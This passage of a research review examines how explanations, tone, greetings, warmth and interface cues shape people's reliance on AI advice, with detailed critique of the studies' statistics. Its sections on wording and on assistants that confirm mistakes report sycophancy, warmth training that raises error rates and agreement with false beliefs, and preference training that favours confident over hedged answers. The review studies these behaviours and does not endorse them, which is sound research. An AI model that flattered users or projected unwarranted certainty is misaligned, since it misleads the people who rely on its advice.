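The two experiments seem to conflict. Visible gender cues led people to resist the advice about women in the biography experiment but to accept more of it in the loan experiment. One plausible reason is that the biography readers in the gendered group saw only gendered words highlighted, while the loan explanations showed gender as one of six bars, next to acceptable reasons such as the size of the loan. The biography readers could also use the text to judge for themselves, whereas most people have little idea who will repay a loan.

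When users have no firm view of a feature, an explanation can lead them to judge it as the model does. In written comments on the loans, participants who saw no explanations judged colleges by their own impressions, and some remarked that they had never heard of a particular college. Participants who saw the bar chart explanations tended to judge colleges as the model did. They gave the misleading feature as a reason, writing that applicants from women's colleges had not attended a good college, although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings.

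Gender was different, because many participants already believed that it should not count and wrote that they tried to ignore it. But ignoring the gender bar does not remove gender from the prediction. Suppose the bars for an applicant are +0.3 for employment, −0.2 for the size of the loan and −0.4 for being a woman. They add up to −0.3, so the model predicts "late". Without gender the total is +0.1, and the prediction should be "complete". A user who ignores the gender bar but accepts the "late" prediction has not corrected for gender. Some participants made a similar mistake even after the disclosure. They accepted a "late" prediction because most of the bars were negative, even though the remaining features together favored "complete".

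If a model uses a feature that seems unfair, people may distrust all of its advice. In the biography experiment, participants rated the model's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average when the explanation showed task-relevant words and 2.54 when it showed gendered words. Participants who gave the lowest rating overrode 52% of the advice, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. The ratio of good overrides to bad ones was about the same at every rating. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the model as unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

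Users can also take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information about the system produced about as much trust as real ones. One participant in the loan study, who had been told of the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A person who reasons this way will treat even an openly displayed bias as a reason to trust the advice.

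### Showing the bias itself

An explanation could show users how biased a model is, rather than which features it used. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans without legal expertise. Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose criminal records came from a real American dataset. The researchers had copied each record across both sexes and two races, so neither characteristic predicted who would reoffend.

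Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice plus a chart of the model's racial bias and the features behind it. Both the advice and the bias in the charts were simulated. The advice was right half the time, and the bias was equally likely to be high or low whether the advice was right or wrong. By the odds formula above, the charts could not help participants identify wrong advice.

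Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, which is consistent with the biography experiment. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the advice without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not significant. Daish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the charts made people fairer. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates and between men and women, and the average gap shrank from condition to condition.

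The difficulty is that participants made more decisions in each successive condition. A person with no bias will still be right more often for one group by luck, and luck matters more over a few decisions than over many. The researchers also took the size of each gap without its direction, so lucky differences in opposite directions could not cancel out. The last row of this table gives the average gap to expect from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, if their decisions are independent:

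| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from luck alone, in points | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |

Chance alone produces a decline about as large as the one in the experiment. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of having different numbers of decisions in each condition, but their results look very much like such an effect. The charts may still have helped, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with equal numbers.

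Another result from the study has a similar weakness. On average, 45% of a participant's parole denials were right when the participant decided alone, compared with 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all denials must have been right in every condition. The 45% probably comes from averaging over people who denied parole only once or twice, or never.

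Chance could explain much of the apparent improvement in fairness with the charts, so there is little reason yet to see a conflict with the loan experiment, in which explanations and disclosure together left decisions no fairer than before. Participants rated the system's usability lower with the charts (65 out of 100) than without them (73), and they identified the direction of the displayed bias only 60% of the time.

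### Nonsense reasons for a sound dose

Much of the advice in these experiments was wrong, but an explanation can also mislead when the advice is good. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight hospital doctors who chose insulin doses for patients with diabetes.

In the main part of the study, the doctors' doses differed from those of an expert panel by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 units with the AI's recommended dose and 0.89 units when the doctors also saw the reasons for it. The difference between 1.01 and 0.89 was not statistically significant. The doctors' confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 7.2 without AI to 7.8 with the recommended dose and 8.5 with the reasons as well.

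For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the real reasons with false ones. They shuffled the model's features and their contributions, so a feature might appear to raise the dose when it should lower it. Experts checked that none of the false explanations happened to make medical sense. The recommended dose still came from the model, and the doctors did not know about the swap.

When the AI gave false reasons, its help became less beneficial and sometimes harmful, especially for the four junior doctors. The doctors probably relied too little on the AI because its reasons made no sense. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop could reflect only lower confidence. With eight doctors and ten cases, the experiment is too small to estimate the harm, but it justifies a larger one.

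The result suggests that experience protects people, perhaps because senior doctors can set the dose without the explanation. It also shows that doctors take in the content of explanations. If they had responded only to the presence of an explanation, shuffled explanations would have worked as well as real ones.

### The case for explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that explanations should be judged by whether they help people make better decisions. Critics usually object that a heatmap or bar chart only approximates how a complex model reached its answer. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts also give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgements, and their colleagues find those reasons useful.

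*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, reports that radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's advice came with a heatmap than when it came alone. Those with heatmaps followed more of the right advice and overruled more of the wrong advice. Neither kind of highlight in the biography experiment produced this improvement.

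Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that an explanation's effect depends on how much effort it saves users in checking the advice, which could explain why results differ so much. When checking is laborious, people may accept the advice to avoid the work, and an explanation that is itself hard to check gives them no reason to stop. When the explanation makes checking easy, they catch more errors.

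A heatmap over a suspected lesion lets a radiologist check the AI's finding quickly instead of searching the whole image. If the marked area contains only a rib, the radiologist can reject the finding within seconds. A chart bar showing that the AI counted a borrower's university against them saves the user no effort, because the user has no repayment records to compare it with.

Schoeffer and colleagues speculate that the same idea applies to their own results. The gendered highlights made it easy to check whether the model used gender, but they didn't make it easier to check whether a particular person was a professor.

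### When a displayed feature could help

Most of these findings fit a distinction between explanations that help users check the model and explanations that help them check its answer. Heatmaps helped radiologists who could inspect the highlighted tissue. They did little for the Michigan clinicians, whose heatmaps gave a clue to the model's bias rather than to the patient's illness. Word highlights and bar charts also showed something about the model to laypeople, who responded by raising or lowering their trust in its advice overall.

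This suggests that, to benefit from an explanation, users must be able to judge the highlighted evidence for themselves without much work. That includes recognising when a feature is irrelevant, which participants in the loan experiment could not do with a women's college until someone told them about it. Users also need a way to reach a better answer once they have discounted the advice, and the display has to reflect what the model used, which heatmaps do not always do. No experiment has varied all of these conditions, and the studies differ in many other ways, so this account remains a hypothesis.

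Showing users irrelevant features could also help if those features appeared mainly with wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a real model might rely on sensitive features in some cases and relevant ones in others, a possibility their design excluded. Suppose a model labels 100 biographies. It relies on gendered words for 20 of them and gets 12 of those wrong. It relies on task-relevant words for the other 80 and gets eight wrong. A user who always follows the model is right 80 times. A user who overrides it whenever gendered words are highlighted is right 84 times. A user who reads those 20 biographies and judges 15 of them correctly, while following the model on the rest, is right 87 times.

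The gain disappears if the model is wrong in only four of the 20 cases with gendered words. Overriding all 20 would then correct four errors but create 16 new ones, and a reader who judged 15 correctly would do worse than the model, which got 16 right. A company that wants users to act on such highlights therefore has to measure how often the advice is wrong when the highlights appear, and how accurately users judge those same cases without the advice.

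## When tone, length and greetings change reliance

Users also respond to how a language model words its advice. That wording depends partly on what human raters preferred during training.

### How raters' preferences shape the wording

To make a chatbot, developers usually train a base model to predict text, then use examples to teach it to follow instructions, and finally train it to give answers that a preference model scores highly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the stage at which models start to sound certain. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the instruction-trained version hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe") more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than it hedged.

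The researchers then gave a publicly available preference model answers to questions about capital cities, worded with different degrees of certainty. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers that expressed certainty 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. Preference models usually convert a gap in scores into a probability:

Chance that people prefer the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

By this formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers means the model predicts that people will choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

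The raters' own choices were far less one-sided. In the ratings used to train that preference model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so raters seem to have penalised hedging rather than rewarded certainty.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a bias against uncertainty. Hedging may instead be a spurious feature of the rating data. When the researchers prompted models from 2023 to state their certainty, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the certain ones. Raters who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often, and the preference model could learn to penalise the hedge itself. Comparing chosen and rejected answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

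Raters may also reward style because it is easier to judge than content. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and failed to catch wrong answers that were well formed. The rating method also changed between rounds, so task density may not be the only cause.

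More recent models still express certainty more often than they hedge, but the difference varies. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested six models that take images and text, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models expressed certainty in roughly 35–50% of their explanations and hedged in 24–48%.

Feedback from ordinary users can shape a model too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that had limited this tendency.

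### Certain, plain and hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to such wording with a trivia game about little-known capital cities. The 25 participants saw a question and only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on both plain answers and answers that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged answers about 10% of the time.

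The company in the earlier example has a chatbot that opens some answers with "I'm completely certain about this". If its users behave like these participants, deleting that sentence will change little, because they will treat the plain answer as certain too.

Three more groups of 25 participants saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen correctly. In the first group, right answers were always worded with certainty and wrong ones with hedges, and participants chose correctly 97% of the time.

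In the second group, the agent gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds, and their accuracy rose only to 86% in the remaining 30, when the wording was reliable again. In the third group, the agent hedged on five right answers. Accuracy was 66% in the first 20 rounds but recovered to 98%. A few confident errors had a longer-lasting effect than a few unnecessary hedges. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so a typical group would probably do somewhat worse.

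### A greeting before the answer

*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar game to test greetings. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer. The points did not affect their pay. Participants saw only the openings of the answers, such as "I believe it's".

Each of the study's three experiments had 50 participants. In the one on greetings, everyone played with two agents that used the same mix of certain, moderately certain and hedged openings. The only difference was that one agent began a random half of its responses with a greeting. The table shows how ratings and reliance changed compared with the agent that never greeted anyone:

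| Greeting | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2% | +7.3% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8% | +15.3% | +2.5% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8% | +10.4% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5% | +2.8% | +0.1% |
| "I can assist you with that." | +12.7% | +4.8% | +1.7% |
| Average | +33.2% | +8.1% | +1.68% |

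If the last column is in percentage points, the average greeting led people to rely on one more answer in every 60. Participants could not see the answers, so they could not limit this extra reliance to the correct ones.

The paper's abstract reports that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent, a figure about 18 times the measured average effect of a friendly greeting. The 30% is the difference in reliance between groups of participants, sorted by how they perceived the greeting agent compared with the other one. Everyone in these groups had met the same two agents, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the greeting. Participants also rated the agents after playing, so some may have rated an agent as competent because they had relied on it.

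Effects were larger in the study's other two experiments. Participants relied on moderately certain openings 58.5% of the time for mathematics questions and 49.6% of the time for law questions. They relied on these openings about 5 percentage points less often when the agent otherwise sounded certain than when it hedged.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of a language model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. Participants read a question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the main test of wording, 179 people saw explanations in three lengths and with three levels of expressed certainty. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

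Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little else by which to judge the answers. This result is about how confident people said they were, not whether they relied on the answers.

An answer's length can be a weak sign of its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that each additional 100 characters in a model's answer was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. At that rate, an answer 500 characters longer would be only 1.6 points less likely to be wrong, which justifies very little extra confidence.

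### A confident tone in flawed reasoning

Participants in the trivia games had no reasoning to examine. Park and colleagues had 800 people each judge one case, which included a moral question about a picture and text and a model's full reasoning about that question. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). Separately, the researchers varied the tone by swapping in words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

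Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Tone significantly changed how often people reported an error, but not their agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize advice less.

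The figures in the first column appear to include sound reasoning, because they average about 46%, which is closer to the 48% average across all the reasoning than to the 58% of flawed cases in which people reported an error. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but these averages do not show that they became worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. The effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people did overlook some real errors.

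Missed errors could still affect reliance even though the average ratings were flat. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error rated their agreement 0.78 points higher and their trust 1.13 points higher than those who noticed it. If missing the error caused those differences, a 10-percentage-point drop in detection would raise average agreement by only about 0.08 points and trust by about 0.11. The actual differences between the hedged and confident tones were 0.08 and 0.14, and an experiment of this size could not reliably detect changes that small. The causation could also run the other way, since people who disagree with a verdict may look harder for errors.

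### Training a model to be warm

These experiments changed the wording but kept the underlying answer the same. Training a model to use a friendlier style can also change its answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten responses, then tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

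The increase was larger in some kinds of conversation. It was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

Several checks point to warmth as the cause of the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models gave shorter answers than the originals, but their errors were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

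One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. A model trained on human text could learn both habits together, so that training it towards one would strengthen the other.

A warm style may also make wrong answers more appealing. In an experiment on searching for information, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm. Agreement with right answers also rose, though not significantly, so the result does not establish that warmth affects agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. Warmth did not change how people checked the answers or people's overall accuracy. Only seven participants mentioned warmth in their comments, and the researchers believe it influenced people without their noticing.

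Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions wrong and users follow half of its wrong answers, making 10 wrong decisions. Warmth training adds 7.4 errors, so if users still follow half, they make 13.7 wrong decisions. If the warmer wording also leads them to follow 55% of wrong answers, they make 15.1. Most of the extra wrong decisions in this example come from the model's lower accuracy.

Comparing users of the original model with users of the warm model would measure both effects together, but counterfactual pairs would isolate the appeal of the wording.

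### An assistant that confirms mistakes

A *sycophantic* assistant agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Sycophancy is more than a surface feature because it changes what the advice says. Bo and colleagues measured its effects on 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two faulty machine-learning models, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a chatbot that corrected misconceptions, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each.

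Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The 4.8% was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement. Students over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot in about 47% of their work and on the corrective one in about 3%.

The students relied on both chatbots about equally often and brought similar misconceptions to each. The sycophantic chatbot therefore harmed them mainly by giving worse advice, rather than by making them more willing to follow it.

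The experiment probably exaggerates the difference from an ordinary chatbot. Students first wrote down their own theories about the faults, and the researchers encouraged them to ask about these. In pilot tests with open-ended questions, the two chatbots had behaved similarly. Both chatbots also received a list of the user's misconceptions from another language model with information about the planted faults. An ordinary chatbot doesn't get such a list, so it would probably correct fewer mistakes than the corrective one did.

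### Ratings and behaviour

People's ratings were a poor guide to these effects, so a company that relied on them would overestimate how much greetings matter and overlook sycophancy. Greetings raised perceived warmth by a third but reliance by less than 2%. The sycophantic chatbot greatly increased over-reliance, yet students did not rate it significantly differently from the other chatbot on helpfulness or reliability. Seventeen of the 24 students noticed no difference related to sycophancy.

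Students did rate their improvement higher with the corrective chatbot and said it helped them consider more alternatives, so questions about specific outcomes may reveal more than general questions about reliability. With only 24 students, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in the general ratings.

### Do the effects carry over to real conversations?

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers from two public collections, along with users' next messages. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified the replies as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

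Users scrutinized hedged answers slightly more. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for hedged answers as for unhedged ones, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. These ratios imply an increase from the overall scrutiny rate of 28.7% to between 29.5% and 30.7%.

The effect of wording looks much smaller here than in the experiments:

| Setting | What people could go by | Outcome | Approximate difference linked to wording |
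|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia game | Opening words only | Relied on the answer | 80 points, certain against hedged |
| Moral questions | The case and the full reasoning | Reported an error | 10 points, confident against hedged |
| Real conversations | The whole answer and their own knowledge | Checked or challenged the answer | 1 to 2 points, hedged against not hedged |

The outcomes differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, the pattern makes sense if people use tone mainly when they have little else to judge by. If so, the trivia game shows how people interpret words of certainty, but those words would affect an ordinary decision less than the game's results suggest.

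The real conversations may also understate the effect. Chatbots do not hedge at random, so they may hedge on questions that users would have treated differently anyway. A user who checked an answer elsewhere and then continued the conversation counts as accepting it, and users who left without replying are not in the data. Biswas and Lin also did not measure whether the answers were correct, so their results show how often users questioned answers but not whether they questioned the incorrect ones.

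The association also depends on the task. In conversations about technical problems, users checked hedged answers slightly more than unhedged ones but challenged them less. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 0.86 times the ratio for unhedged answers. Hedging in these conversations may lead users to ask for clarification instead of objecting.

Users were more likely to check or challenge answers that referred to research, experts or reports than answers that did not. About 32% of the answers contained such references, but only 1.3% contained a web address. This does not show that the references caused the extra scrutiny, because chatbots may mention experts more often on disputed questions. The software that detected the references was also right in only about two-thirds of the cases that a person reviewed.

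Wording alone only weakly predicted what users did next. Features of the answer gave an AUC of 0.551, barely better than guessing, while the topic, type of request and position in the conversation gave 0.592. Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. A chatbot provider would have to vary the wording at random to measure the effect of tone in ordinary use.

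## Warning and training users

Developers cannot always remove a misleading feature as soon as they find it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) cites research in which fixing one failure often caused others, so some practitioners avoided updating their models. In the meantime, a developer can tell users about the problem, present the advice differently or train users to spot errors.

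A good intervention leads users to follow wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often. Only some of the experiments on such interventions used misleading features. The others used wrong advice of any kind, and their results may not apply to misleading features, because errors tied to a feature form a pattern that users could in principle learn.

### Showing users the training data

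A developer could show users a sample of the training data and let them judge it. Someone who sees that every happy face in the sample is white might expect the system to misread happy Black people. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar tested this in three online experiments with 769 people. Participants looked at sample images for a prototype that classified facial expressions, then said whether they thought it treated racial groups equally.

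In the first experiment, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black. The second tested samples that left out a racial group, for example by showing only white people in both categories. The third used these samples, their opposites, and a sample in which race and emotion were unrelated. It recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants.

Most participants in all three experiments reported no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They usually noticed bias only when they saw the system classify white faces correctly and Black faces wrongly. Black participants were more likely to see a problem in the sample, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

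These answers do not show why the display failed. Some people may have missed the pattern, while others may have seen it without realising that a model would learn it. A caption pointing out the pattern would help the first group, but the second would also need to be told how the pattern affects the system's output. The experiments measured perceived bias, not reliance, so they cannot show whether people who noticed the pattern went on to reject the right advice.

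Showing users that the training data have accurate labels can do harm. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of happy and sad faces with either all the labels correct or half of them wrong. Some participants then saw the system classify two white and two Black people, either getting all four right or only the two white people.

Correct labels raised participants' rating of the data's credibility by about three points on a seven-point scale. People who found the data credible said they were more willing to follow the system's advice, even after they had seen the system misread both Black faces. In that case, though, credible data no longer raised their rating of the system's competence. Through its effect on credibility, correct labelling added an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points to their willingness to follow a visibly biased system.

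Correct labels don't show that training data is free of spurious features. If a dataset contains only smiling white people and sad Black people, a model can learn to use race to judge emotion even if every label is right. A racially diverse set of images can also link race to emotion. Yet in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, signs that the training images or the labellers were racially diverse raised trust and expectations of fairness.

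Displays like these take little of users' time, but they can reassure users about an untrustworthy system. Asking users to label some images takes longer and did not make the data seem more credible. Chen advises designers against asking users to do this, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen publishes research exploring algorithmic bias and trust in artificial intelligence* (2023).

### Flags instead of instructions

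A system can also present the same prediction less forcefully. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers assigned each man's race and religion at random, so neither helped predict whether he was dangerous.

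The researchers trained one language model to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat all groups alike. Some participants received an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence when the model favoured calling the police, and no flag when it favoured medical help. A control group without AI advice showed no significant bias.

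The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no difference. If participants called the police for 30% of white men, for example, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40% of African-American men. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

| | Clinicians, instruction | Clinicians, flag | Non-experts, instruction | Non-experts, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
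| Biased model: African-American against white man | 1.54 | (1.12) | 1.55 | (1.02) |
| Biased model: Muslim man against religion not mentioned | 1.49 | (0.79) | 1.72 | (0.83) |
| Biased model favours police, against medical help | 2.82 | (0.87) | 3.82 | (0.99) |
| Unbiased model favours police, against medical help | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.87 | (1.18) |

Biased instructions made both groups' decisions unequal, and clinical experience did little to prevent this. With flags, participants showed no significant bias. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. The evidence for this is stronger for religion than for race. Comparing instructions and flags directly, using the published confidence intervals, shows a clear difference for religion in both groups, but the differences for race could be due to chance.

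The last row of the table shows that flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, and non-experts barely responded to it. Clinicians still followed its flags to some extent while ignoring those of the biased model. The researchers suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. Clinicians might not have ignored a model with a subtler bias.

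The researchers did not score individual decisions as right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether flags prevented more bad decisions than good ones. Changing an instruction to a flag is easy, but it helps only if users make good decisions without the AI. The participants could do so because they had a full description of each emergency and, on average, did not judge the men by race or religion. If users share the model's bias, less forceful advice will not remove that bias from their decisions.

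### Disclaimers, highlighted words and implicit answers

Chatbots commonly carry a notice telling users to check the answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a disclaimer with two more elaborate interventions. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. For each task, they gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The study tested wrong advice in general, and half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

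One group saw unaltered advice. The other three saw one of these versions:

- The disclaimer was a sentence after the advice that asked users to verify it.
- Uncertainty highlighting coloured the words to which the model had given a low probability, with pink for those below about 61% and red for those below about 37%.
- The implicit answer gave the reasoning without the conclusion. For the jars, it left out the last calculation, so users had to do it themselves.

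On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers both led people to reject significantly more wrong advice. People also followed correct advice less often, but not significantly. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance (p = 0.04), which the researchers measured as the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following harmful advice. None of the three interventions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

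The evidence that the disclaimer worked is weak. It comes from two questions, and the researchers compared three interventions without adjusting for the number of tests. The effect also did not recur with the jars, where no intervention improved the measure. There, the implicit answer made people less likely to move towards advice, whether it was good or bad.

The ratio of how often users follow right advice to how often they follow wrong advice can mislead, because it can rise when users simply become less willing to follow any advice. Suppose an intervention cuts the rate of following right advice from 60% to 40%, and of following wrong advice from 40% to 20%. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points.

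Implicit answers took users significantly more time, and highlighting made them rate the advice less favourably. Highlighted words are also easy to misinterpret. A model may give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit, not because the fact is uncertain. And a model that relies on a shortcut can give a wrong answer a high probability, so highlighting may miss those errors.

A disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, but Bo and colleagues expect users to stop noticing it over time. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, medical students followed as much of ChatGPT's diagnostic advice when it came with the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes as when it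 didn't.

### Confidence indicators and sources

A chatbot can show how confident it is in each answer or where the information came from, instead of attaching the same warning to every answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most participants also saw an indicator, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or a row of source icons.

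People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence level, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively, so high stated confidence raised ratings as much as correctness did.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the confidence level was itself a misleading feature. It raised the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The experiment shows that people respond to such indicators, but not whether accurate ones would help them. It measured trust and perceived accuracy but gave participants no decision to make, so the indicators' effect on reliance is also unknown.

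After rating the answer, participants learned whether it was right. Differences between the types of indicator then disappeared, which is unsurprising because people who know the right answer no longer need an indicator. Stated confidence still affected trust, which fell further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should err on the side of stating low confidence. That would be sensible where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, but it would also encourage under-reliance.

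Even an accurate confidence percentage can mislead users who misunderstand it. In interviews with eight AI users, some took the figure to be the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or its agreement with a source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and a user who believes that has no reason to check it again.

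Users can check the sources an AI cites. Blanchard and colleagues found that citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers more reliably than explanations did, which they attribute to the lower effort of checking. But users have to open the sources to check them, and only 14 of the 1,000 AI users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they always verified answers. One interviewee admitted to skipping the sources when in a hurry. People in the experiment saw the source icons only in a screenshot, so the experiment does not show whether checking the sources would have helped them.

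### Describing where the AI fails

Developers who know which cases a model gets wrong can warn users on those cases alone. Cabrera and colleagues call such warnings *behavior descriptions* and tested them with 225 people. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked without AI, some had advice from a simulated AI system, and some had both the advice and the descriptions.

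Each participant judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one problem group and one of five from the other. For the hotel reviews, the problem groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, they were two pairs of similar species. A description told users how often the AI was right on that kind of item, or how often it confused the two species.

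The researchers controlled which advice was wrong, so no model was relying on exclamation marks. But the errors clustered around a recognisable feature of the input, as they do when a model relies on a shortcut. This makes the experiment more relevant to misleading features than experiments with scattered errors.

People who had both the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had only the AI. It is therefore uncertain whether the descriptions themselves helped, especially with only about 25 people in each group.

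The descriptions helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker. People given only the AI's advice did worse on these birds than people without AI, and adding the descriptions removed that disadvantage. The descriptions did not significantly improve results in the other five problem groups. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the experiment as showing that people detected errors better in all three tasks.

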